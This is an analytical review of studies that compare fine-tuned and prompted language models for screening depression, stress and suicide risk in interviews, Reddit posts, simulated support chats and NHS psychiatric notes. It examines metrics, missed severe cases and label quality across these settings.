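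Evidence on current models is thin partly because publication is slow. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, by Kim, Son and colleagues, was published in September 2026 but tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had run in the summer of 2025. All three models' assessments of symptoms in 101 cancer patients agreed well with those of psychiatrists. The researchers reviewed the cases where GPT-4o and the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant, and attributed 39% of them to real ambiguity in what the patient had said.

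None of the models above could resolve ambiguity by asking another question. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Persian. Two psychologists then read the transcripts and judged whether each one supported a diagnosis. A version of the system with a notepad, interviewing advice and diagnostic references agreed with them on that question in 79.6% of 49 cases, compared with 65.4% of 52 cases for a plainly prompted version. The gap of about 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17, so it could be due to chance. The psychologists also judged only the transcripts, so if the model never asked about a symptom and the volunteer never mentioned it, the case would be missing from the reference labels too.

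## Social media posts: small models trained on depression, stress and suicidality

Researchers can get thousands of labelled examples from social media, far more than from clinical interviews, but the labels are weaker because nobody has examined the writers. Most studies use Reddit, where people write at length under pseudonyms, often in forums devoted to depression or suicide. Small fine-tuned models have done well on this material since 2023, but some of their reported advantages shrink or disappear when the scores are compared on the same scale.

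### Fine-tuned models against GPT-4 in 2023

*Mental-LLM* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets up a comparison that several later studies reuse. It defines six tasks using four collections of Reddit posts. Two of the tasks require a level of severity instead of a yes or no.

| Dataset | Tasks | Source of the labels | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaddit | Stress | Crowd workers reading passages | About 52% |
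| DepSeverity | Depression (yes/no and four levels) | Annotators reading posts | About 27% |
| SDCNL | Suicidal ideation | Largely the forum a post came from | About 51% |
| CSSRS-Suicide | Suicide risk (yes/no and five levels) | Four psychiatrists reading users' posts | About 78% |

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Alpaca (7 billion parameters) and FLAN-T5 (11 billion), on all six tasks at once. They compared the resulting models, Mental-Alpaca and Mental-FLAN-T5, with prompted 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly on balanced accuracy.

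Mental-FLAN-T5 averaged 0.72 across the six tasks and Mental-Alpaca 0.70, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for GPT-3.5. The GPT averages use the best-scoring prompt for each task, picked after seeing the scores, which favours those models, so the real gap was probably a little larger. Fine-tuning also needed little data. Training on 5% of the training set, about 140 posts for the stress task, was enough for Alpaca to outperform its untuned version on every task.

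Mental-RoBERTa, a much smaller model adapted from the RoBERTa encoder for mental-health text, also averaged 0.72. However, it needed a separately trained copy for each of the six tasks, while one copy of Mental-Alpaca or Mental-FLAN-T5 could handle them all.

The fine-tuned models' advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar data. On another set of Reddit posts, Mental-Alpaca's balanced accuracy for depression was 0.60, down from 0.78, but still higher than GPT-4's 0.51, which is close to chance. On short messages about everyday stress, GPT-4 did better, scoring 0.85 to Mental-Alpaca's 0.82.

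Later studies support the idea that fine-tuning helps, but not that small models match larger ones without it. *Beyond Scale* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on the same six tasks, using prompts without fine-tuning, and described them as comparable to GPT-4. On the yes-or-no tasks, the small models had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.66 for a group of larger ones. However, Alpaca and FLAN-T5, which were not fine-tuned either, lowered the larger group's average. GPT-4 beat the best small model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, by 0.06 to 0.08 on every task. Adding worked examples to the prompt let the small models overtake GPT-4 on stress, but not on depression.

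Training closes that gap even for very small models. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Mental Health Text Classification* (2026) compared a fine-tuned SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, with prompted GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024. On 200 posts from the stress dataset, SmolLM2 was 75.5% accurate, GPT-4o 67.5% and GPT-4o Mini 65.0%. On 200 posts from a five-way classification task, the figures were 70.5%, 64.5% and 60.0%. With samples this small, differences of under about nine percentage points could be due to chance, so SmolLM2's leads over GPT-4o are tentative.

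### How Menta learns from rare classes

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Menta*, tried to handle all six tasks with one model that runs on a phone. They started from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They applied LoRA at rank 16 to parts of the attention layers, which control how much each word's representation draws on other words, so they trained about 0.1% of the parameters. During training, they sampled the tasks in set proportions so that the larger datasets would not dominate, and gave rare classes extra weight.

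They also changed the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct label)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over all N posts. Every post counts equally. In the four-level depression task, 73% of posts belong to the "minimal" class, so a model can reduce its loss a lot by doing well on those posts, even if it does poorly on the rest.

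Balanced accuracy treats the classes equally, but a training program can't optimise it directly. It depends on counts of right and wrong answers, and a tiny change to the parameters usually leaves every answer the same. The program therefore gets no information about which way to adjust them. Zhang and colleagues built a smooth approximation, starting with a margin for each post and class:

m = z_c − log Σ exp(z_k), summed over every class k other than c

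The z values are the model's raw scores for each class. The margin is positive when class c outweighs all the other classes combined. The next step turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−αm))

If α is 1, s is exactly the probability that the model gives to class c. A larger α pushes s towards 0 or 1, which makes it behave more like a count of right answers. Averaging s over the posts that truly belong to class c gives a "soft" recall for that class, R_c. The new loss is one minus the weighted average of these recalls:

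balanced-accuracy loss = 1 − (Σ γ_c × R_c) / (Σ γ_c)

The weights γ_c allow some classes to count more than others. Finally, the researchers add this loss to the ordinary one and sum over the tasks:

total loss = Σ λ_t × (cross-entropy + β × balanced-accuracy loss)

Here λ_t is the weight of each task and β sets how much the new loss matters.

For example, take ten posts, two of them by depressed people, and set α and the class weights to 1. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on each of those two posts and 0.9 on each of the other eight. The soft recalls are 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.55, and the loss is 0.45. Raising the probability by 0.1 on one of the two posts by depressed people cuts the loss by 0.025. The same increase on one of the other eight cuts it by about 0.006, so each post by a depressed person counts four times as much as each of the others.

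If the posts being scored include none from a particular class, the method's formula sets that class's recall to zero. This adds a constant to the loss but doesn't help the model learn to recognize the class, which could be a problem for rare classes such as suicide attempts.

### Menta's scores on a common scale

Across the six tasks, Menta averaged 0.637 in accuracy and 0.564 in balanced accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, which Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned, was within 2% of Menta on both measures.

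In their abstract, the researchers say that Menta is more accurate on depression and stress than models with 13 billion parameters. The models in question are Mental-Alpaca and Mental-FLAN-T5, which actually have 7 and 11 billion. More importantly, the scores listed for them are the balanced accuracies that Xu and colleagues published, while the scores listed for Menta are plain accuracies. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier work had not measured balanced accuracy for large models, which may explain the mix-up. Menta's own balanced accuracies appear elsewhere in the paper and allow a fairer comparison:

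| Task | Menta, plain accuracy | Menta, balanced | Mental-Alpaca, balanced | Mental-FLAN-T5, balanced | GPT-4 (2023), balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Depression | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Depression, four levels | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Suicide risk | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
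| Suicide risk, five levels | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

On balanced accuracy, stress remains roughly a tie, but Menta no longer leads on depression. On the four-level depression task, it scores 0.75 on accuracy but 0.38 on balanced accuracy. Always answering "minimal" would score about 0.73 and 0.25, so Menta's accuracy is only slightly above that baseline. The comparison on this task is less certain than the others because Xu and colleagues define balanced accuracy as the mean of recall and specificity, which can be extended to four classes in more than one way.

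Menta does worse than both larger fine-tuned models on all three suicidality tasks, on every measure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim an advantage on those tasks in their abstract, but they list suicidality detection among Menta's strengths in their conclusion. Menta also does worse than the 2023 version of GPT-4 on every task except stress and yes-or-no depression detection.

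For a screener, it matters more how many cases Menta missed. The researchers' results tables do not include recall, but for a yes-or-no task, one can work it out from the two kinds of accuracy and the prevalence p:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

For depression, combining this formula with the balanced accuracy gives a recall of about 58% and a specificity of about 88%, so Menta missed roughly two in five depressed posts. For suicide risk, recall was about 44% and specificity about 76%, so Menta missed more than half of the at-risk users. Flagging every user in that dataset would have been 78% accurate. The special loss was meant to even out performance across classes, but recall was still about 30 percentage points below specificity in both tasks.

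The suicide-risk task may have too little data. It covers 500 users, 72% of them in the training set, and their posts average 1,783 tokens per user. A version of Menta trained only on this task had a balanced accuracy of 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. The full model also made errors on long, messy inputs. In one example, it classified a thread as suicidal behaviour when people in it were urging someone not to kill themselves. The researchers attribute this error to repeated stray text containing the word "behavior".

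The abstract's other main claim, an average improvement of 15.2% over the best untuned small models, is hard to check. Several untuned models have reported scores below 0.30 on suicidal ideation, where random guessing would score about 0.50. The prompts in the appendix are also numbered differently from the tasks in the main text, so some of these scores may belong to other tasks.

### Running a screener on a phone

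Menta's clearest advantage is that it can run on a phone, without sending anyone's posts to a company's servers. Zhang and colleagues compressed it to a 2.33 GB file, at about four bits per parameter, and installed it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. It used about 3 GB of the phone's 8 GB memory. Phi-4 Mini used slightly less, at 2.6 to 2.9 GB.

Menta took about 5 to 13 seconds to process a post, depending on the task, and 20 to 28 seconds to process a user's collected posts. That is fast enough to check what one person writes each day, but it would be slow for a large archive. The phone took almost 11 hours to process the 3,553 posts in the depression dataset. There is no fee per post, but processing uses the phone's battery.

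The phone version cuts off each input after 6,000 characters, or very roughly 1,500 tokens of English. It would therefore ignore some of what the more prolific users in the suicide-risk dataset wrote, possibly including the text that indicated their risk.

Open-weight general-purpose models can also run locally, so a clinic can keep text private without using a fine-tuned model. At four bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 GB for the parameters alone, which is too much for that iPhone but manageable for a clinic's workstation. Whether the clinic should choose the larger model depends on how many cases that model misses.

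### Gemma 3 against fine-tuned BERT and BART

*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, April 2026) tested nine open-weight models on DepressionEmo, a collection of about 6,000 Reddit posts. Annotators had marked each post for eight emotions linked to depression, including hopelessness, loneliness and suicide intent. The researchers gave each model a post and the list of emotions, with no worked examples, and asked it to mark each emotion true or false. They compared the results with published scores for models fine-tuned on the same collection, including BERT, an encoder, and BART, a related model that can also generate text.

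The table includes some of these models. Its last two columns convert recall and precision into errors per 100 emotions that annotators marked as present.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 14 | 30 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 17 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 23 | 28 |
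| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 16 | 43 |
| Samantha-Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 10 | 71 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, prompted | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 67 | 7 |

Gemma 3 came within 0.05 F1 of the fine-tuned BART without any training on the task. Gulino and Petrucci reasonably call this competitive, especially for anyone without labelled data. But Gemma missed 23 emotions while BART missed 14, with almost the same number of false alarms. For screening, that is a substantial advantage for the fine-tuned model.

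The researchers suggest that size is the main predictor of performance among the prompted models, but their results support this only at the smallest size. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had the same F1 (0.73) as a version of Qwen-3 with 14 billion. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 was far worse and missed two thirds of the emotions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that untuned models with about 1 billion parameters often failed to produce a usable answer, and took this size as a lower limit. But the limit seems to apply mainly to prompted models. Fine-tuned encoders are even smaller and do well on posts, probably because they only have to learn one decision and don't have to follow written instructions.

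Gulino and Petrucci also used Gemma to score 469,692 newer posts for severity. Suicide intent counted for 3 points, hopelessness and worthlessness for 2 each, and the other five emotions for 1 each. A total of 7 or more meant severe depression and a high alert. A post that expresses only suicide intent scores 3, which counts as mild, so even a model that recognised every emotion perfectly could leave a suicidal post without an alert. A post can reach 7 without suicide intent if it expresses hopelessness, worthlessness, sadness, emptiness and loneliness.

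The rule also flagged about 43% of posts in Reddit's main depression forum as severe, or some 70,000 posts in 17 months. Nobody had labelled these posts, so we don't know how many were flagged correctly.

### Specialised models on older foundations

Samantha-Mistral is a version of Mistral 7B adapted to psychology, so comparing the two gives some idea of the adaptation's effect. For every 100 emotions present, Samantha-Mistral found six more than plain Mistral but raised nearly 30 more false alarms, so fewer than one in five of the additional flags were correct. The adaptation seems to have made the model more likely to flag emotions without making it much better at recognising them. The adapted model might still suit a service that especially wants to avoid missed cases and has staff to review the flags.

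MentaLLaMA is a better-known specialised model, made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on mental-health data from social media. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) tested it alongside 20 general-purpose models on 24,750 synthetic patient descriptions. Language models wrote the descriptions from diagnostic rules for 23 disorders, which a psychiatrist had checked. Each question offered four possible diagnoses, and some had two correct answers.

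MentaLLaMA was the least accurate model. Its 13-billion-parameter version was right 23% of the time, compared with 33% and 34% for two smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the most accurate at 63%. Even on clear summaries written like medical notes, the larger MentaLLaMA scored 52%, compared with 80% for Gemma and 85% for Llama.

The benchmark's creators attribute this to MentaLLaMA's reliance on the older Llama 2 and call for specialised models built on newer ones. That is plausible, but they did not test Llama 2 without the extra training, so we can't tell from their results whether the training helped, hurt or made no difference. MentaLLaMA had also been trained for a different task, classifying and explaining social media posts. The result is good evidence against assuming that a specialised model will beat a newer general-purpose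 one, but weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

More elaborate training doesn't necessarily help. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) compared several training methods on interview transcripts, using a four-way label that combined anxiety and depression. The best BERT model had a macro F1 of 0.352, while larger models fine-tuned with LoRA, or a more compressed version of it, reached 0.33 to 0.34. The highest score was 0.380, from ORPO, a method that trains a model to prefer right answers over wrong ones. Without a more even mix of classes, ORPO scored only 0.318. Even with one, its average recall across the classes was 0.372, compared with BERT's 0.367. Almost all of the improvement came from precision, so the extra training did little to reduce missed cases.

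### What the labels record

On the stress dataset, models of very different sizes got similar scores. BERT had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and Mental-RoBERTa 0.83, with Menta and the two larger fine-tuned models in between. SmolLM2 was 81% accurate on the full test set. Since a small encoder did about as well as a model with 11 billion parameters, the labels may be limiting both. Crowd workers sometimes disagree about whether a stranger's post shows stress, and no model can consistently predict which label they chose in those cases.

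Xu and colleagues describe the suicidal-ideation labels in SDCNL as manual annotations, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the dataset's creators labelled posts from suicide forums as suicidal and posts from depression forums as not suicidal, then used an automatic method to correct likely mistakes. A post describing suicidal thoughts in a depression forum could therefore still be labelled not suicidal. If a model flagged that post, it would be counted as a false alarm, while a model that missed it would be scored as correct.

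Menta's results may reflect some of this noise. A version trained only to detect stress had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on suicidal ideation, while the version trained on suicidal ideation itself reached 0.63. With clean labels, one would expect the second version to score higher, although the test set had only 379 posts and the difference could be due to chance.

Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, used a much larger Reddit collection, labelled by forum membership and explicit suicidal language. They relabelled the suicidal posts as "at-risk" for depression, arguing that suicidal thoughts are one of its official symptoms. The ordinary posts were mostly about daily life and outside events, so a model could do well partly by recognising the topic, which would not help it distinguish a suicidal person from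 someone who is sad or grieving.

The researchers also balanced the collection to 116,037 posts of each kind. Their model, which combines RoBERTa with a network linking similar posts, had a recall of 93.1% and a precision of 89.7%, which imply a specificity of about 89%. If only 1% of posts indicated risk, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 8%, or more than 11 false alarms for every correct flag.

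The suicide-risk labels in CSSRS-Suicide are the strongest of the group, because practising psychiatrists assigned them using an established rating scale. But the psychiatrists could judge only what people had posted. A depressed person who writes only about football would count as a non-case in any of these datasets, so a recall of 86% on posts does not mean a model would find 86% of ill people.

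Better labels may also change which kind of model performs best. *Exploring Large Language Models for Detecting Mental Disorders* (Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues, 2025) compared large language models with encoders and simpler methods on five Russian-language datasets. The large models did best on small, noisy datasets with texts of varied length and style. When the training texts came from people with clinically confirmed depression, encoders and models based on simple features of language could match them.

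## Simulated support conversations: fine-tuned models that missed every severe case

Someone talking to a chatbot may take several messages to reveal that they are in danger, whereas a Reddit post is complete when a model reads it. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who led the work on Menta) tested how well models judge the risk in such conversations. The fine-tuned encoders were by far the most accurate models, but they labelled no severe cases correctly. Several prompted models found every severe case but got most of their other answers wrong.

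### A thousand conversations written by GPT-4o

Real conversations between distressed people and chatbots are private, so the researchers generated 1,000 artificial ones from public posts. Psychology experts first labelled posts by type of concern and level of risk, using a protocol inspired by the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool. GPT-4o then turned each post into a ten-round conversation, playing both the person seeking support and the supporter. Each conversation followed one of eight "dialogue intents", such as venting, asking for help, avoiding the subject, recovering or escalating towards a crisis.

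| Risk level | Share | Concern type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Related | 56.9% | Not Related | 56.9% |
| Moderate | 14.4% | Ideation | 24.1% |
| Minor | 12.1% | Behavior | 10.0% |
| Unsure | 9.8% | Unsure | 3.6% |
| Severe | 4.5% | Attempt | 2.3% |
| No Risk | 2.3% | Supportive | 1.9% |
| | | Indicator | 1.2% |

"Not Related" covers general mental-health support with no explicit suicide risk. The researchers used 700 conversations for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, with roughly the same mix of labels in each.

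They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict both labels. Their version of RoBERTa encodes the original post and each round separately, then learns how much weight to give each part. The six prompted models received instructions and five worked examples, too few to cover all six risk levels or all seven concern types.

### Accuracy and severe cases in opposite order

Zhang and colleagues report recall as percentages. The counts below are calculated from those percentages, which are consistent with a test set of eight severe and 23 moderate conversations. For three of the models, the researchers give only a range for moderate cases.

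| Model | Released | Risk-level accuracy | Severe found (of 8) | Moderate found (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2019 | 68% | 0 | 21 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 2018 | 68% | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 2022 | 35% | 6 | 5 to 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 2024 | 30% | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 2024 | 28% | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 27% | 8 | 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, prompted | 2024 | 25% | 8 | 5 to 13 |
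| LLaMA 3.3 70B, prompted | 2024 | 23% | 8 | 5 to 13 |

The less accurate models found more of the severe cases. A model that always answered "Not Related" would have been about 57% accurate, which is higher than any prompted model. In these figures, the two kinds of model differ by more than 30 percentage points in overall accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls them comparable.

There were only eight severe cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for severe recall is 0% to 32% for RoBERTa and 68% to 100% for GPT-4o. The differences among the prompted models could easily be due to chance.

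RoBERTa did better than the prompted models on moderate cases, finding 91.3% of them compared with 21.7% to 56.5%. Across severe and moderate cases together, RoBERTa and GPT-4o-mini each classified 21 of 31 conversations correctly. RoBERTa's errors included every severe case, while GPT-4o-mini's were all on moderate cases.

The researchers do not report precision for severe cases, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with GPT-4o's perfect recall. GPT-4o gave the right risk level to 40 of the 150 conversations, and 19 of those 40 were severe or moderate. Of the 119 conversations that were neither severe nor moderate, it mislabelled 98, while RoBERTa mislabelled 38. Some of GPT-4o's errors may be harmless, since labelling an ordinary support conversation "No Risk" or "Minor" instead of "Not Related" would not alarm anyone. But if GPT-4o had called even a quarter of those 98 severe, three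 in four of its severe flags would have been false.

The prompted models also did worse at identifying concern type. They found only half of the conversations labelled as suicide attempts, although the test set probably had just two or four of these. None found more than 44% of the conversations labelled as suicidal behaviour. BERT and RoBERTa found no conversations in either category, but they found 87% and 89% of those about suicidal ideation, more than any prompted model.

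### Why a trained model might never answer "severe"

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoders overfitted to moderate cases, but did not run an experiment to find the cause. The training set contained only about 31 severe conversations, which likely contributed.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how many examples BERT needs to learn a rare class. They trained it to find names in text after removing nearly all the training sentences that contained one type of name, such as places. BERT needed at least 25 of these sentences to begin recognising the type, and its performance levelled off at around 100. On biomedical text, the minimum was nearly 50. Judging a whole conversation is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over, but 31 examples could plausibly be too few.

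The training objective probably made this worse. Suppose a model learns to recognise elevated risk but can't tell severe cases from moderate ones, and its training set has about 100 moderate conversations and 31 severe ones. Ordinary cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives each of these conversations a 76% probability of being moderate and 24% of being severe. If the program picks the most probable label, it labels them all moderate, so it finds every moderate case and no severe ones. This is close to what RoBERTa did.

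The concern-type results fit this explanation better than a shortage of examples. The encoders were trained on about 70 conversations labelled as suicidal behaviour, more than twice the number labelled as severe, but still missed every suicidal behaviour case in the test set. Suicidal ideation, which is easy to confuse with suicidal behaviour, was more than twice as common.

RoBERTa's average recall also suggests that it relied on two of its six possible answers, "Not Related" and moderate. Its recall averaged 0.3155 across the six risk levels, so the six recalls add up to about 1.89. Moderate cases contribute 0.91 and severe cases nothing. The remaining 0.98 is roughly what a model would get by recognising nearly all the "Not Related" conversations and almost none of the rest. This inference is tentative because the paper gives BERT the same accuracy and average recall for risk level, to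 four decimal places, even though the two models found different numbers of moderate cases. One row may be a copying error.

If RoBERTa did label the severe cases "moderate", a service that sends both levels to a human reviewer would still catch them, but one that reserves its emergency response for "severe" would not. The researchers do not report which labels the eight conversations received. They also do not report trying a lower decision threshold for "severe", which might have caught some of these cases but would have escalated more moderate ones.

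The encoders' 512-token limit is a weaker explanation for the missed cases. The ten rounds of a conversation average about 430 words in total, very roughly 570 tokens, and the original post adds another 208 words. If the post came first in BERT's input, the last five or six rounds of a typical conversation would have been cut off, which could hide a risk that emerges late. But RoBERTa encoded each round separately and still missed every severe case.

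### The same problem in other datasets

The rarest classes are usually the most severe, which makes it hard to tell whether trained models perform poorly because a class is rare or because it is severe. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used a dataset that separates the two. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from Reddit's suicide forum into four levels. The most severe level, "attempt", was the most common, with 212 posts, while the second-least severe, "ideation", was the rarest, with 54.

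The trained models had trouble with ideation, the rare level, but not with the severe one. A logistic regression based on word frequencies never predicted ideation, even though it had about 43 examples of it in each round of training. It still had the second-highest accuracy of all the methods, at 56.8%. Classifiers built on two encoders had an F1 of only 0.15 to 0.21 for ideation, though the researchers had not fine-tuned the encoders.

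Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted without examples, was the most accurate model at 59.1%. No method, prompted or trained, exceeded an F1 of 0.324 on ideation. When Krishnan and colleagues merged the top two risk levels into one group and the bottom two into another, the logistic regression scored an F1 of 0.858 for the higher-risk group, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.836 and the newer Claude Fable 5 at 0.773. A trained model can therefore separate the individual levels poorly and still compete with prompted models at flagging people for review.

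More examples seem to help even when the class stays rare. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese group chats from Telegram for *SuiChat-CN*. Suicide attempts made up about 6% of the labelled training material, not much more than the severe share in MHDash, but this came to about 400 examples. After fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had an average F1 of 88.2 across six classes, compared with 70.7 for a prompted GPT-5 and 75.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma must have found some of the attempts, because missing any class entirely would have limited its average to 83.3.

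The comparison probably overstates how well the fine-tuned models perform. The training labels came from agreement among 17 open-weight models, including a version of Gemma 2, and the researchers excluded the 36% of conversations on which too few models agreed. Learning to reproduce a consensus on clear cases is easier than judging ambiguous ones.

Encoders can detect suicidal language in other settings. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025), BERT had a recall of 98.6% on Reddit posts with explicit suicidal content, compared with about 80% for GPT-5.

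Performance does not always fall as a class gets rarer. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), the best fine-tuned models were better at separating high-risk calls from the rest than at separating at-risk calls, a broader and more common group. One fine-tuned English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls, with six false alarms among the other 42 calls. However, most of the fine-tuned models found a smaller share of high-risk calls than of at-risk calls.

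### Good ordering, missed emergencies

RoBERTa also did best at putting MHDash's conversations in order of risk, as measured by Kendall's tau (τ). This statistic compares every possible pair of conversations. A pair is concordant if the model and the labels agree on which conversation is riskier, and discordant if they disagree. Many pairs are tied because there are only a few risk levels, so a common version adjusts for ties:

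τ = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and N is the total number of pairs. T₁ is the number of pairs with the same true label, and T₂ is the number with the same predicted label. The result ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect agreement) and is near 0 when there is no relationship.

For example, take ten conversations, of which two are severe, three moderate and five without risk. A model labels both severe ones "moderate" and gets the rest right. Each of the five risky conversations ranks above each of the five safe ones, which gives 25 concordant pairs and no discordant ones. There are 45 pairs in total, 14 tied on the true label and 20 tied on the prediction:

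τ = 25 / √(31 × 25) ≈ 0.90

The model orders the conversations very well but finds no severe cases. If it also labelled the moderate conversations "minor", it would score a perfect 1, because τ does not measure whether the labels are correct.

RoBERTa's τ was 0.656, compared with 0.593 to 0.622 for GPT-4o and the two LLaMA models and 0.444 for GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as strong. But the eight severe conversations appear in only about a tenth of the 11,175 pairs of test conversations, so a model can rank them badly and still score well. Two thirds of the conversations in the full dataset are labelled "Not Related" or "Unsure". These labels have no obvious place on a severity scale, and the researchers do not explain how they ranked them.

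The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini, despite its lower τ, is safer for triage than RoBERTa. That is reasonable if a "severe" label triggers the emergency response, since RoBERTa would never trigger it. It does not establish whether the response team could handle GPT-4o-mini's false alarms.

### Labels from the post, words from the model

The experts labelled the original posts, and each conversation inherited its post's labels. But GPT-4o wrote each conversation to follow an assigned dialogue intent, which could change how risky it sounded. Of the 120 conversations written to escalate towards a crisis, 67 have the concern type "Not Related". A model that flagged one of these could be marked wrong even if the conversation did sound risky. Conversely, a recovery conversation could keep a high-risk label after the person had started to feel better. Recovery was one of the two intents on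 which the models did worst on average.

The researchers compared each conversation's meaning with that of the original post and discarded outliers. This should remove conversations that wandered off topic, but not necessarily those in which the risk had changed. RoBERTa may have had an advantage because its input included the original post, on which the experts had based their labels. The paper does not make clear whether the prompted models were also given it.

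GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the conversations. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found, mainly in translation experiments, that models tend to score better on tests they have written. The effect was smaller when the model only wrote the test than when it also graded the answers, and people labelled the MHDash conversations. Familiarity with its own writing also can't be the main reason GPT-4o found every severe case, because both LLaMA models found them all too.

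The newest models in the comparison date from December 2024, and no published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on these conversations. Real chats may also be harder to classify than simulated ones. When Wang and colleagues gave 22 prompted models worked examples and asked them to classify real group chats, the models recognised between 12% and 82% of suicide attempts. In a separate test, models recognised few attempts early in a conversation and many more once they had read most of it.

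## Psychiatric records: a prompted open-weight model against a fine-tuned classifier

Clinicians write psychiatric notes, and they usually already know whether the patient has self-harmed. A model therefore extracts facts that are in the notes but that the hospital can't easily search for or count. Recent self-harm matters most, because the risk of suicide and of further self-harm is highest soon after an episode.

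*Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted model with a fine-tuned one at finding self-harm in notes from Oxford Health, an NHS trust in England. The prompted model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in March 2025, and the fine-tuned model was RoBERTa. Gemma found more of the notes that recorded self-harm, but RoBERTa found more of those that recorded recent self-harm.

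### The notes and the labels

The trust's database held more than 5.2 million notes on 43,791 adults with a psychiatric diagnosis, written between 2016 and 2022. The researchers picked 1,000 patients at random and used Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, to flag notes that might mention self-harm. It flagged 11,655 notes, far more than the annotators could read, so the researchers randomly selected 1,352 of them.

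Two specialists in self-harm research developed the labels. Any intentional self-injury or self-poisoning counted as self-harm, whatever the motive, but thoughts, plans and threats did not. Notes that recorded an act also received a timing label: recent (within 90 days before the note), historical (earlier than that) or unknown. Both specialists independently labelled 160 of the notes. They agreed more closely on whether self-harm had occurred than on when, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 and 0.71 respectively, where 1 is perfect.

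The researchers put 1,084 notes in the training set and 268 in the test set, and no patient had notes in both. They kept Gemma's parameters fixed and wrote a prompt that defined self-harm, stated the 90-day rule and required a quotation as evidence. They revised the prompt using half the training notes and checked it on the other half.

They also trained RoBERTa twice, once on 542 notes and once on all 1,084. They call the first version the like-for-like comparison because Gemma's prompt was refined on the same 542 notes. But they also used the labels on the other 542 to decide when the prompt was good enough, so the version trained on all 1,084 is probably the fairer comparison.

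### More self-harm found, but fewer recent cases

This table compares Gemma with that stronger version of RoBERTa. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Label | RoBERTa precision | RoBERTa recall | Gemma precision | Gemma recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm present | 0.94 (0.88–0.98) | 0.81 (0.71–0.89) | 0.92 (0.86–0.98) | 0.91 (0.86–0.95) |
| Self-harm absent | 0.92 (0.89–0.96) | 0.98 (0.96–0.99) | 0.96 (0.93–0.99) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |
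| Recent | 0.67 (0.56–0.79) | 0.86 (0.76–0.94) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.75 (0.59–0.90) |
| Historical | 0.65 (0.10–1) | 0.11 (0–0.29) | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | 0.53 (0.28–0.77) |
| Unknown timing | 0 | 0 | 0.32 (0.07–0.62) | 0.44 (0.11–0.68) |

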